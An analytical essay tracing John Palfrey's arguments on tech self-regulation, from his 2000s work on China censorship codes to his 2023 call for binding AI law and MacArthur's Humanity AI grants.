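# John Palfrey's public arguments on the limits of AI industry self-regulation

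## Palfrey and voluntary internet rules before AI

John Palfrey is an American scholar of internet law who argues that society should not leave the direction of artificial intelligence to the companies that build it. From 2002 to 2008 he ran the Berkman Center for Internet & Society, a research centre at Harvard Law School. He also taught at the law school and was a tenured professor there from 2008 to 2012. Since 2019 he has been president of the MacArthur Foundation, a Chicago philanthropy with an endowment of over $9 billion, according to his curriculum vitae.

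In 2026 Palfrey said that self-regulation had failed and asked for enforceable limits on AI companies. In the 2000s, during the dispute over internet censorship, he had argued instead that companies should first write their own code of conduct and that Congress should hold off on legislating. How much his position has changed depends on what he meant by a code and what he expected to come after it.

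Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a rule. Industry self-regulation means that companies write, apply and enforce their own rules, and no public authority can compel them to comply. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to follow a practice, with no legal penalty attached to the promise itself. Binding rules are requirements in law or regulation that a court or public agency can enforce.

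If an American email provider publicly promises not to give Chinese police the names behind dissidents' accounts, the company itself decides whether it has kept that promise. If it hands over a name anyway, it gets bad press. The Global Online Freedom Act, a bill before Congress in those years, would have legally barred companies from releasing private user information to foreign governments except for "legitimate foreign law enforcement purposes". The Justice Department would have decided what qualified, according to *Palfrey Testifies on Complying with Foreign Censorship Laws*, from the OpenNet Initiative, a university research consortium that Palfrey helped to lead. In a hearing that the House Committee on International Relations published as *The Internet in China* (2006), the bill's sponsor, Representative Christopher Smith, said it also included a right to sue for aggrieved parties.

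Palfrey came to support a common code that companies would write with outsiders taking part, and that someone other than the companies would check. This is stricter than a promise on a company's website, but it gives no court or agency the power to order companies to comply.

### Testimony on China, 2005–2006

Palfrey's research on censorship came first. In April 2005 he presented the results of his consortium's tests of the Chinese internet to the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress (Palfrey, 2005). Volunteers inside China ran software on their home computers to see which sites would load. The researchers also browsed the web through Chinese proxy servers, posted on three popular Chinese blog services and sent test emails on forbidden subjects. China blocked 90% of the Chinese-language sites they tested about the *Nine Commentaries*, a critique of the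 Communist Party, but fewer than 10% of the sites that came up in searches for words like "pornography".

The finding in that statement that mattered for Palfrey's later argument was that internet providers, cybercafés and blog hosts each did part of the blocking. Chinese law made the author, the host and even the reader liable for banned content. Palfrey did not propose a company code or an American law in the statement.

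By early 2006 it was clear that American companies were also helping the Chinese government censor the internet and prosecute its critics. Yahoo had supplied account information that helped Chinese authorities convict the journalist Shi Tao, who received a ten-year sentence in April 2005. Microsoft had shut down the blog of Zhao Jing, a critic of the government, and Google had just opened a censored Chinese search engine. Smith called the companies before a House hearing on 15 February 2006, and Palfrey submitted a written statement for the record.

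In the passages quoted in the Berkman Center's post *The Internet in China*, Palfrey said companies could themselves become more open with users, more protective of civil liberties and more accountable. He thought Microsoft, Yahoo, Google and Cisco deserved applause for their increasingly clear public statements about China. He also said Congress might have to act. He opposed any outright ban on doing business in China because he thought it would hurt democracy there in the long run, but he saw many lesser options "if it is clear that the industry cannot solve its own problem".

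Palfrey's position in 2006 was already that industry should go first and Congress should follow if industry failed. Others at the same hearing saw no reason for Congress to wait. Smith said he would welcome a company code and would introduce his bill within days. Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch, whose statement appears in the House Committee on International Relations record, also wanted both a code and a law. His argument for a law is the hardest to reconcile with Palfrey's position. He argued that a company refusing a Chinese request on its own authority invites a confrontation, and that an American statute would give it an excuse. His model was the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids American companies to bribe foreign officials. He noted that Congress had passed it despite the familiar complaint that competitors would pay the bribes instead.

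Soon after the hearing, academics from Berkeley, Oxford and Palfrey's own Berkman Center began work on a global code of conduct, according to Human Rights Watch's *Company, Government, Investor and Other Responses*. Palfrey took part in the process he had recommended, and some of the companies involved had helped to fund his centre. His own list of the centre's donors during his years as director includes Google and Microsoft. It also includes MacArthur, Ford and Soros, and nothing in it shows that company money shaped his views.

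### The 2007 case for a code

Palfrey made the argument most fully in *Reluctant Gatekeepers* (2007), a chapter in a World Economic Forum report. He argued that states cannot censor the internet alone because the network runs through private companies, so they make those companies do it for them, often as a condition of a licence. The number of states filtering the internet had grown from a handful in 2002 to more than two dozen. He and Rogoyski had made a related point the year before in *The Move to the Middle*, which described governments shifting their attention from the people at the ends of the network to the intermediaries closer to its centre.

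These cases were unusual for regulation because the company did harm by obeying the law, which largely explains why a voluntary code looked sensible. The Chinese government had direct authority over the company's conduct in China, but it was also demanding the censorship. Binding rules against the censorship would have had to come from the company's home country. An AI company that releases an unsafe product under pressure from competitors is in a very different position, so a preference for codes in the censorship case does not automatically carry over to it.

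His objections to starting with home-country law were mostly practical. He thought statutes would be blunt and would take so long to pass that the problem would have changed by then, making law a "hopelessly trailing indicator". A patchwork of national laws could make things worse. He partly agreed with Malinowski, accepting that a "hands-tying" statute modelled on the bribery act might help with parts of the problem, but he doubted that it would resolve the conflict. He thought law should be "a component of a solution, but not the primary approach".

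Getting competing companies to agree on detailed practices is also slow, which weakens the complaint about speed. Participants began drafting the code after the February 2006 hearing and were still working on it in May 2008. Palfrey acknowledged the difficulty, calling the prospect of such an agreement "daunting".

Palfrey asked for a "strong, enforceable code of conduct". He said that a critical part of it would be either enacting it into law or setting up an institution to monitor the companies and deal with violations. That institution should include people from non-governmental organisations and others with no direct financial stake in the result, and might also include state regulators. He cited as a precedent the Sullivan Principles, a code for companies operating in South Africa under apartheid, which he described as principles that states could later convert into national law.

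A few months later he restated the case for a general audience with Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard colleague, and the two were more candid about what could go wrong. In *Catalysts for corporate responsibility in cyberspace*, Palfrey and Zittrain (2007) wrote that self-regulation can amount to "the fox guarding the chicken coop". Companies that stay out gain an unfair advantage over those that join. Because nobody is bound, the arrangement could collapse, or its members could weaken it, at any time. As a remedy, the two proposed giving the industry's consensus "the status of law over time".

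They already had an example of the second problem. Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Vodafone and TeliaSonera were in the talks, but Cisco, Websense and Secure Computing, which sold products and services directly to governments, were not. The op-ed also gives the monitoring institution a softer role than the chapter does. In the chapter it was to enforce against violations, while in the op-ed it was to support the companies and point out their shortcomings.

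Palfrey already treated law as the fallback, although his texts give two different accounts of when it should arrive. In the 2006 statement, Congress acts if the industry fails, whereas in the 2007 pieces legislators write the code into law once it has proved stable, meaning the industry has succeeded. He and Zittrain also called the Global Online Freedom Act "a second resort" and suggested that the threat of legislation might improve behaviour more than a statute would. Together, these accounts come close to implying that law will eventually arrive whatever the companies do. But he never supplied a deadline, or a test for deciding that the voluntary stage had gone on long enough, so a company that does not want a law has every reason to keep the talks going.

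When the Senate took up the question in May 2008, Palfrey and his colleague Colin Maclay urged support for the code process "in lieu of strong legislation at this time", according to the Berkman Center's notice *US Senate hearing on "Global Internet Freedom"*. Palfrey wrote that it would be "premature to act now with blunt legislation", because American companies would stay away from China and local companies with fewer scruples would replace them. According to the OpenNet Initiative, he proposed that Congress fund research and technology to promote internet freedom, offer companies incentives to join the code, and consider writing the code into law once it existed.

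Arvind Ganesan, also of Human Rights Watch, replied in *Global Internet Freedom* (2008), his written testimony for the hearing, that a voluntary initiative does not apply to companies that do not join. Governments like China's are good at dividing companies and pressing them one at a time, with access to a lucrative market as the reward. He thought voluntary rules would be weakest where the stakes were highest, when police want to identify a dissident.

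Palfrey and Zittrain had conceded the first of these points. They had a good answer to the second, that companies acting together can refuse demands that one company cannot. Human Rights Watch had supplied a precedent: in 1999 technology companies and trade agencies jointly made China drop a demand for their encryption codes. But those companies were protecting their own commercial secrets. It is much less clear that companies would stay united to protect one user's identity, and on that question Ganesan seems to have had the stronger argument.

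### The Internet Safety Technical Task Force

While the China code was still in draft, Palfrey was also chairing the Internet Safety Technical Task Force, a US group on children's safety on social networks. The task force, which published *Enhancing Child Safety and Online Technologies* (2008), grew out of an agreement between US state attorneys general and MySpace, then a leading social network. They announced their joint principles in January 2008, and the task force started work in February. It had 29 members, according to the Berkman Center's *Internet Safety Technical Task Force Releases Final Report*. They included Facebook, Google, Microsoft and MySpace, along with child-safety groups and companies that sold safety software.

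The attorneys general had asked how far existing technology could reduce the risks to minors online. The group started with the research on those risks, and some of the results conflicted with the public alarm about predators. Bullying and harassment, mostly by other young people, were the most frequent threats. Young people reported sexual solicitation by other minors more often than by adults. A child's psychological and family circumstances predicted risk better than the sites or technologies the child used. The group also cautioned that much of the research on adult offenders predated social networks.

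An advisory board then reviewed 40 technologies, including age verification, and was left in "a state of cautious optimism". Almost all the technologies raised privacy or security problems. The Internet Safety Technical Task Force advised the attorneys general not to endorse any one technology or set of them. It wanted companies to develop a range of tools, agree on standards, share good practice, measure whether these efforts worked and give researchers anonymised data. It also wanted more money for schools, police and social services. In the executive summary, every recommendation to companies is something they "should" do, not a legal duty.

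This is limited evidence of Palfrey's general view. The attorneys general had asked about technology, not whether to legislate. Palfrey chaired the group but was not the report's sole author, and the report was not a consensus document; members attached separate statements. Its account of what social networks were doing for safety also drew on submissions from eight of the networks, a fair example of the checking problem that he and Zittrain had raised the year before. More relevant to his general view is the report's remark that the networks' new safety measures were due "in no small part" to the involvement of the attorneys general. The companies had acted while officials with the power to sue were watching them, which is roughly what the 2007 op-ed had predicted about the threat of legislation.

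### After 2008

The talks on censorship produced the Global Network Initiative. The Berkman Center lists it among its past projects, in partnership with the Center for Democracy and Technology and Business for Social Responsibility, which had chaired the drafting of the code. The initiative was still operating in December 2021, when its deputy director spoke at the event transcribed in the Atlantic Council's *Inside a new effort to define and promote tech transparency* (2021).

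The voluntary arrangement did not collapse quickly, though Palfrey and Zittrain had feared it might. Survival is the easier part of the test, because an organisation can last for many years while its members keep giving governments whatever they ask for. Judging whether the code worked would require someone with access to the companies' records, and no stake in the answer, to determine how often members refused requests they would otherwise have granted.

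It is harder to tell when Palfrey's own emphasis changed. In January 2011, during the protests in Egypt, he was still addressing companies, judging by the headline of a *New York Daily News* piece he lists, "Twitter and Facebook, step up". On 5 April 2021 he gave the Klinsky Lecture at Harvard Law School, titled "Technology and the Public Interest", which was also the name of a first-year course he had been teaching there since 2020. The title is compatible with almost any view of regulation. The next firm date is November 2023, when he called the underregulation of technology a relic of the 1990s in an op-ed.

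Palfrey later stopped arguing that lawmakers should wait before legislating, but "reversal" overstates the change. He told the Senate in 2008 that legislation was premature, but he also told it to consider turning the code into law, and he had already described the main weaknesses of self-regulation in print.

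## 2023: the call for binding AI law

Palfrey's emphasis changed before he took up AI. Harvard Law School's *Should the internet be treated like a public utility?* quotes him as saying in his Klinsky Lecture of April 2021 that the absence of regulation he remembered from 2001 "does not make sense today, if it ever did". He wanted the law to treat social media like a public utility. The assault on the US Capitol that January had strongly influenced the course he was teaching, and social media seems to have turned him against waiting to regulate. AI was not yet prominent in his public statements. Inside Philanthropy's *How John Palfrey Is Leading MacArthur Into a New Era of Philanthropy*, a long profile from 12 October 2023 that drew on an interview with him, covers local news, racial equity and grant-making but never mentions AI.

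On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. In a 12 November op-ed in The Hill, *Underregulating tech is a relic of the 90s*, Palfrey asked Congress to pass binding laws on AI.

### The argument in The Hill

Palfrey wrote that American policymakers declined to regulate the internet in the 1990s because they feared stifling innovation and losing ground to other countries. He also pointed to a "cyberlibertarian" belief that the new technology deserved different treatment from everything before it. In that climate Congress passed Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Palfrey blamed it for leaving women, children and people of colour more exposed to sexual harassment, revenge porn, voter suppression and eating disorders. He argued that Congress should act immediately because AI could compound those harms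 and researchers had shown that the companies' own technical safeguards were easy to break.

He attributed the hands-off approach to technology companies and their supporters. He did not mention that he had told the Senate in 2008 that legislation was premature. That advice was about censorship abroad, so it doesn't contradict the op-ed, but the case for waiting once had more disinterested defenders than the op-ed suggests.

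Palfrey wanted Congress to require careful testing of new AI systems before release. He also wanted Congress to "close the most dangerous loophole of Section 230", support digital rights, set guidelines for AI development, and create incentives for tools that treat people equitably. He announced that MacArthur and nine other foundations would spend more than $200 million on public interest work.

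Palfrey's op-ed left out most of what a law would need. He named no regulator or penalty, and he did not say which systems companies would have to test or which part of Section 230 he considered the most dangerous loophole. If a company tested a model, found that it helped criminals break into hospital networks, and released it anyway, it would still comply with a statute that only required testing. A newspaper op-ed does not need the detail of a draft bill, but in 2007 Palfrey had at least described an institution to monitor companies and deal with violations.

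He also called testing one of the best protections against everything from bias to catastrophic cybersecurity risks. *AI Regulation*, a paper from Stanford, points out that calls to regulate AI rest on many different conceptions of harm. Testing whether a hiring tool disadvantages women has almost nothing in common with testing whether a model can write working attack code, and a regulator that is good at one kind of testing may be useless at the other.

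### What the executive order required

Palfrey described the order as requiring "rigorous safety measures for companies" and careful testing before release, and he wanted those requirements to become "the law of the land". The order required much less of companies than he described.

Most of the White House's 2023 executive order on AI gave instructions to the government. New America's *Public Interest Technologists React to Executive Order on AI* (2023) describes it as 20,000 words of guidelines and directives for federal agencies. Brookings' *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?* lists eight guiding principles, from safety to civil rights, which agencies were to turn into guidelines and reviews. Data & Society's *Decoding the AI Executive Order* (2023) noted approvingly that the mandatory protections for people's rights applied to the federal government's own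 use of AI.

The main duties on companies rested on the Defense Production Act, a law meant for securing supplies in a national security crisis. The New Atlantis' *A President's Council On Artificial Intelligence* (2023) said this strained the law's purpose. A company training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its security measures and the results of its safety tests. No publicly known model had used that much computation. Anyone acquiring a very large computing cluster also had to disclose its location and computing power. Reason (2023) reported complaints from technology investors that this treated computing itself as dangerous.

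These were duties to report; the order set no standard a model had to pass and gave no official the power to stop a release. The reports went to the government, which may be why Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI* found that the order did almost nothing to require new transparency in AI development. A firm selling a biased résumé screener to private employers had no new duty to test it.

So Palfrey was asking Congress for a general duty to test before release, which the order did not contain. Copying the order into statute would have produced only a reporting rule for a few large developers. A general testing duty would have been much stronger, but it would have needed details that he left out. Sears, who directs MacArthur's technology programme, was more careful, writing that the order went "a long way" on civil and human rights concerns but that new laws would do more to prevent harm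 and give victims redress.

### The revocation, and US law in late 2026

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring the companies to report regularly, but had not finalized it by then.

This is the best evidence for Palfrey's preference for statute. A president ended the reporting duties with one signature, whereas repealing an act of Congress takes a vote in both chambers. It is weaker evidence that Congress could have done better in 2023. Biden used an order, and stretched a defence law to support it, largely because no AI statute was close to passing.

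Federal policy has since relied on voluntary commitments. According to a Hoover Institution paper, a June 2026 order created a voluntary scheme for companies to share frontier models with federal evaluators and stated that it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. The White House and AI companies reached an accord that autumn. It lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight, as Wheeler (2026) complained in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*.

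Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before but unlikely to do so quickly. Existing federal AI statutes are narrow. The Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request.

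State legislatures have done more. They considered over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects from deepfakes to rogue AI systems, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. These laws come closest to what Palfrey wanted, though they too mainly require disclosure. They may not last, because a House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

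Palfrey (2026) wrote in *Holding up more voices in this big week* that AI had "very few meaningful limits from governments of any kind". He was right about the US federal government, though the claim was somewhat unfair to California's state government.

### Does the Section 230 analogy hold?

Palfrey wrote in his op-ed that two 2023 Supreme Court rulings, one involving Google and the other Twitter, disappointed people who wanted Section 230 eliminated, because the justices kept "the status quo". The Court left the law as it was without ruling on what Section 230 means.

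In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, relatives of a man who died in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the group use their services. The justices held unanimously that this did not amount to aiding and abetting the attack under the Anti-Terrorism Act. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the family of a student who died in the 2015 Paris attacks argued that YouTube had recommended Islamic State videos. Unlike *Taamneh*, that case raised Section 230, but the Court declined to address it because the family appeared to have little or no claim left after *Taamneh*.

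*Taamneh* complicates Palfrey's account because the companies won without needing Section 230 immunity. It illustrates the defenders' main argument that Section 230 only matters where somebody would otherwise be liable, and much harmful speech is lawful. A post that glorifies starvation diets can seriously harm a teenager, but the First Amendment generally protects its author, and a court is unlikely to hold the site liable just for hosting it. Revenge porn fits Palfrey's argument much better. Nearly every state had made it a crime by 2023, and even when a victim could sue the person who posted the images, Section 230 often barred a suit against the site.

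Palfrey's own example, the suit that dozens of states had just brought against Meta, also shows that the immunity is not total. The states built much of their case on the design of Meta's products and what the company told the public, so that it would not depend on what users post.

Defenders also point to legal costs. Masnick and Beadon argue in *Section 230* that the provision is valuable because it gets baseless cases dismissed as early as possible, before legal fees ruin a small site. *Section 230*, a retrospective on the law, reports the related worry that platforms would moderate much less without it. EFF, the digital rights group, calls it the best protection for free expression online. These arguments don't show that Congress could not narrow the law, but Palfrey's op-ed doesn't address them.

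Courts have been doing part of what he asked Congress to do. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability and does not prevent a lawsuit from going ahead. Masnick and Beadon published an angry account of the ruling, arguing that it removed the part of the law that mattered. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress in May 2024 would have ended Section 230. The Ash Center's *Sunset and Renew* welcomed the draft but argued that repeal without a replacement would not be enough.

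For AI, it matters more whether the immunity covers text that a model writes. Section 230 protects a service from liability for information "provided by another information content provider", which the statute defines as anyone responsible even in part for creating the information. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person, the company that built it seems at least partly responsible for that text. Justice Gorsuch suggested as much at the *Gonzalez* argument. Chris Cox, who wrote the provision with Ron Wyden, said in Marketplace's *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn't protect AI chatbots* that plenty of existing laws penalise companies whose AI does harm. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* calls this the generally accepted view and notes that AI companies have faced defamation and wrongful-death suits, one of which has ended in a settlement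 while others continue.

Reason's *A.I. Needs Section 230 To Flourish* argues, by contrast, that the immunity covers AI, because otherwise two senators would not have needed to introduce a bill removing it. This inference is weak, since legislators often write bills to settle a doubtful point. The argument for immunity is stronger when a chatbot merely repeats what a user or a website supplied. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

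If the common view is right, the analogy fails at its most specific point, because AI companies did not start out with the protection that Palfrey blames for the harms of social media. Closing a loophole in Section 230 would then do little about chatbots. It would still matter when someone makes a fake nude image with AI and posts it on a social network, because the network is hosting another person's content.

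The broader comparison, about timing, holds up better. Wyden and Cox, writing in Fortune (2023), likened 2023 to 1995, when the internet was about to take off, though they opposed proposals that would let government decide what platforms publish. The Institute for Family Studies' *Learning from Section 230* argues that Congress could repeat the mistake by freezing state AI laws while passing no comprehensive federal law. That is a closer parallel than Palfrey's, because in 1996 Congress exempted one industry from part of the ordinary law rather than simply leaving the internet alone.

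Others draw the opposite lesson from the same decade. In a lecture published by Marquette Law School (2024), the speaker contrasts the light regulation of the early internet with a "regulatory tsunami" that might wipe out generative AI.

### The case for waiting

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, gives the fullest argument against what Palfrey proposed. He describes a cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate, and traces it from the printing press through comic books to ChatGPT. He argues that the resulting laws tend to be bad because legislators can't know enough about a technology that is still changing, and because the best-organised interests, here the largest technology companies, shape the rules to suit themselves. His recent example is a Mississippi law that made social networks verify users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor to the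 big platforms, left the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply.

He would rely instead on existing general law, such as contract law, criminal law and the law on compensation for injuries, and let judges adapt it case by case. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) add that early regulation cuts short the period in which people learn what a technology does.

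This counts against Palfrey's testing rule more than against his view of Section 230. By Dickinson's own standard, Section 230 looks like a mistake, or at least suspect, because Congress wrote it for one new technology and displaced general principles of liability. Narrowing it would bring those principles back. But general law mostly works after the damage, and only if the victim knows about the harm and can prove its cause. An applicant rejected by a biased screening tool, for example, usually never finds out why.

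Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, objects that statutes go out of date. City Journal quotes him as writing that technical definitions expire and that "regulatory text ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline". Palfrey made nearly the same complaint in 2007, and he doesn't explain in his op-ed why the problem had become less serious.

A loosely worded AI law is riskier now than when Palfrey wrote, because the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to fill in details, so Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) goes too far in concluding that legislators must now get definitions right in the text because they can no longer leave them to agencies.

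Events have given Gavoor some support. According to *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026), AI companies' badly designed experiments in the summer of 2026 led to cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the US. The models involved were still in development and testing. A law of the kind Palfrey proposed in 2023, which requires tests before release, would not have covered these incidents because it is based on the assumption that the danger starts at release.

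Careful drafting can deal with some of this. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that rules target uses and impacts and rely on technical proxies sparingly. The executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations is such a proxy. A duty to take reasonable care not to attack other people's computers would not need updating with each generation of models.

The critics' alternatives also have problems. Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (2026) argues for informal pressure from national security officials, on the grounds that Congress isn't capable of regulating AI well and AI can change in weeks. The essay, published in March, cited the absence of major catastrophes as evidence for this system, a few months before the cyberattacks. City Journal advocates self-regulation, but its main model is FINRA, a private body that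 oversees American securities firms with enforcement powers backed by Congress and a public agency. That isn't strictly industry self-regulation, and it is close to the code with legal force that Palfrey proposed in 2007. Gavoor also concedes that companies regulate themselves partly to avoid government intervention, so the threat of legislation has to be credible.

Palfrey replies that waiting also does harm. He wanted Congress to "regulate now based on what we know", because people had already lived with the consequences of Section 230 for nearly three decades. Palfrey (2026), in *Have you turned into an AI Prepper?*, still wanted limits "while there is time". The critics don't have a good answer to the harm done by delay, particularly harm that no court can undo. But Section 230 was also an early law, and it has proved very hard to change, which is a reason to be careful about the next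 one. Palfrey asked Congress to "cement AI safety in the law for generations to come". A law that expired unless Congress renewed it every few years would protect better against early mistakes, though it could lapse if Congress were too divided to renew it.

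## 2024–2025: independent expertise and philanthropic money

Palfrey addressed his 2023 op-ed to Congress. Two years later, with no general AI law in sight, he turned to philanthropists. In *Future Problem-Solving* (2025), an essay for *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he urged them to fund civil society groups so that they could have a say in how AI develops. These are organisations outside government and business, such as research institutes, advocacy groups, universities and community groups.

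### The *Dædalus* essay

Palfrey observes that two main actors shape AI, the technology industry and a patchwork of governments. Companies follow business interests, which may not match what the public needs. Governments try to constrain the technology but too often lack the technical skill to do it well. The few people who help make the rules come from a handful of companies and powerful states. He thinks civil society has too little say, and he wants foundations to fund efforts to change that.

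On Palfrey's view, foundations should pay for independent engineers to examine AI systems. Suppose a hospital buys software that decides which patients a doctor sees first. The vendor wants to sell it to more hospitals, the health regulator may have nobody who can examine the model, and the patients' association cares about the result but has no engineers.

Palfrey wrote that nonprofits in fields like teaching, health care and the justice system lack "the remit, the power, or the resources" to shape AI. This is plausible for a patients' association but less true of the specialist groups he goes on to praise, among them the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), Data & Society and TechEquity. Those groups already have the remit, and they mainly lack power and money.

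Palfrey gives too little support for his inference that weak governments call for stronger charities. If regulators lack technical skill, the obvious remedy is to hire people who have it. A charity can find the flaw in the hospital's software, but only a regulator or a court can force the software off the market. The best reply, which Palfrey doesn't make, is that a new president can dismiss or ignore government experts, while independent ones will still be there.

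Palfrey wrote that some "building blocks" of a better technology policy were in place, and he named the 2023 executive order. He was writing in spring 2025, a few months after President Trump revoked the order, but his endnote doesn't mention the revocation. This looks like an oversight, because elsewhere he took account of the change of government, calling a foreign-aid statement "a vestige of the past" and Kamala Harris the "then-Vice President". The omission matters because the order was his only example of government moving in the right direction.

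He was blunter about self-regulation than he had been in the 2000s. He wrote that the industry's promises since the mid-1990s to regulate itself and to involve communities in its designs "have not come to fruition". He gave no example of a broken promise and cited no study. He also didn't mention the censorship code he had promoted, which had at least produced a lasting organisation. The essay contains little to persuade a reader who doubts that self-regulation failed, and the AI companies' own record is a better test of the claim.

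In his essay on philanthropy, Palfrey explicitly set aside the risk that AI could end humanity and the concentration of power in a few states and companies, though he called both worthy of attention. Leaving out existential risk mainly affects which grants look worthwhile, since someone who fears losing control of advanced models would spend much more on testing and securing them. Leaving out concentration of power is harder to defend, because he ends by complaining that past policy left "too much power in the hands of too few". He needed to address whether a better-funded research institute would change much if a few companies own the models and the computers that run them.

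Some of his suggestions also fit badly with his diagnosis. He proposed that foundations fund ethics and equity training for technology leaders and developers, so that they would pursue long-term benefits to society over short-term profit. If companies behave badly because of their business interests, such training probably won't help much. His example of machine translation fits the diagnosis better. Masakhane, an African project, builds translation tools for languages that offer companies little profit. Palfrey noted that when technology firms support such work, they may keep the resulting data to themselves.

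Palfrey still saw a role for law. In *Advanced Introduction to Law and Digital Technologies*, a short textbook published in September 2025, he and Gasser argue that digital innovation must evolve in step with law, according to the publisher's description. In 2007, Palfrey had expected law to trail behind innovation.

### How a grant becomes influence

A grant pays people to research or draft something, but it cannot force a company to act. It has an effect only if someone with power over the company, such as a legislator, a judge or a large customer, uses their work.

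MacArthur has worked on this theory for years through its Technology in the Public Interest programme. In *Navigating the rise of advanced AI with governance*, the foundation wrote that technology companies were spending heavily on lobbying to shape the rules. It accepted that they should help inform regulation but said they "cannot be relied upon to act alone". Palfrey's own argument is very similar. According to the foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest*, the programme hopes to produce shared methods for evaluating and auditing AI, and to give civil society a coordinated part in shaping laws and standards. In *Oversight to advance a people centered future with AI*, Sears and Castleberry recalled that the people doing this work in 2020 did not think of themselves as a field, and described what exists now as "emerging, if fragile".

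The MacArthur Foundation put the theory into practice when it announced $10 million in grants in support of Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations that it co-chairs. It listed eight recipients.

| Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | $2 million | Expand its work on national security and AI |
| Brookings Institution | $2 million | Help decision-makers understand AI and write policy |
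| London School of Economics | $2 million | A global forum on AI and social science |
| New America | $1 million | International dialogues and related work on AI and geopolitics |
| Pulitzer Center | $1 million | A network of journalists reporting on AI's effects |
| Washington Center for Equitable Growth | $1 million | Research and meetings on measuring AI's effect on the economy and workers |
| Data & Society | $500,000 | Civic engagement and public conversations about AI |
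| Human Rights Data Analysis Group | $500,000 | AI infrastructure for civil society |

Research on jobs is probably the easiest of these to connect to a law. Legislators who want to retrain or compensate workers need numbers first, and AI companies have an interest in supplying flattering ones. Help with drafting policy matters most to congressional offices without technical staff. Such offices can use analyses like the ones Brookings, New America and Data & Society had published on the 2023 executive order.

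Journalism can have an effect without any new law. If a reporter shows that a welfare agency's software wrongly accuses people of fraud, the agency may drop it within weeks. Public data and tools work more slowly, by letting charities do their own analysis without renting everything from the companies they study. Palfrey emphasized public data and tools in his essay, imagining open datasets that would help people find solutions to climate change in a fraction of the time. The Good Lobby's *Can we fix the future*, a sympathetic response from a civil-society group, treats opening up platforms and datasets as one of Palfrey's two main ideas.

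Convening is the hardest to assess because a conference can succeed by every measure its organisers use without any company changing its conduct. The London forum and New America's dialogues account for $3 million of the $10 million.

None of the eight descriptions mentions testing companies' models or checking their safety claims. This is surprising because in 2023 Palfrey had called testing one of the best protections, and MacArthur's programme lists auditing among its aims. Other grants may cover this work. In the announcement, Palfrey said people had an opportunity to "design systems with robust ethical frameworks and guardrails". "Guardrails" is his general word for limits on technology, but here he seems to have meant technical rather than legal limits, since he was talking about design.

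### From $200 million to $500 million

The ten foundations behind the $200 million pledge of November 2023 agreed to align their grants with a framework from Vice President Harris, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* (2023). The priorities included protecting democracy and rights, using AI to improve people's lives, and helping workers through the changes it brings. The agreement tied the effort to a politician who left office less than fifteen months later.

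Ten foundations launched Humanity AI on 14 October 2025, committing $500 million over five years, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025). Omidyar Network and MacArthur co-chair it, and the other members include Ford, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard. Each member must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, the humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The MacArthur Foundation used driverless cars and automated credit decisions as examples for the security area, so that area isn't mainly about the most advanced models. Palfrey justified the coalition by saying that "the stakes are too high to defer decisions to a handful of companies".

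The $500 million has two parts. Members make "aligned" grants from their own budgets, and these were due to begin in autumn 2025. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages a pooled fund, which began making grants in 2026. The founders describe the whole sum as new investment, but it probably overstates how much extra money civil society is getting, because foundations might well have made some of the aligned grants anyway.

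MacArthur's $10 million is aligned money. The pooled fund announced its first awards on 12 May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* makes the awards sound larger than they were, because the fund awarded $8 million and set aside the other $10 million for an open call. Ten organisations received $500,000 each. The remaining $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by Data & Society that begins with community meetings in libraries.

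Humanity AI (2026) opened the call on 10 September, with applications due by 21 October. The call covers education, labour and culture, but not democracy or security. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers between $75,000 and $1 million per project and excludes work that is only research. Its examples include workers organising for enforceable standards on AI in the workplace and a coalition challenging AI surveillance there. These projects are much closer to putting pressure on companies than most of MacArthur's eight grants, which went largely to think tanks and research institutions.

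More than a year into the five-year commitment, MacArthur and the pooled fund have itemised $18 million in awards, under 4% of the amount committed. The true total is presumably higher, because this excludes the other nine members' own grants. The coalition gave no figure for those in its May and September announcements.

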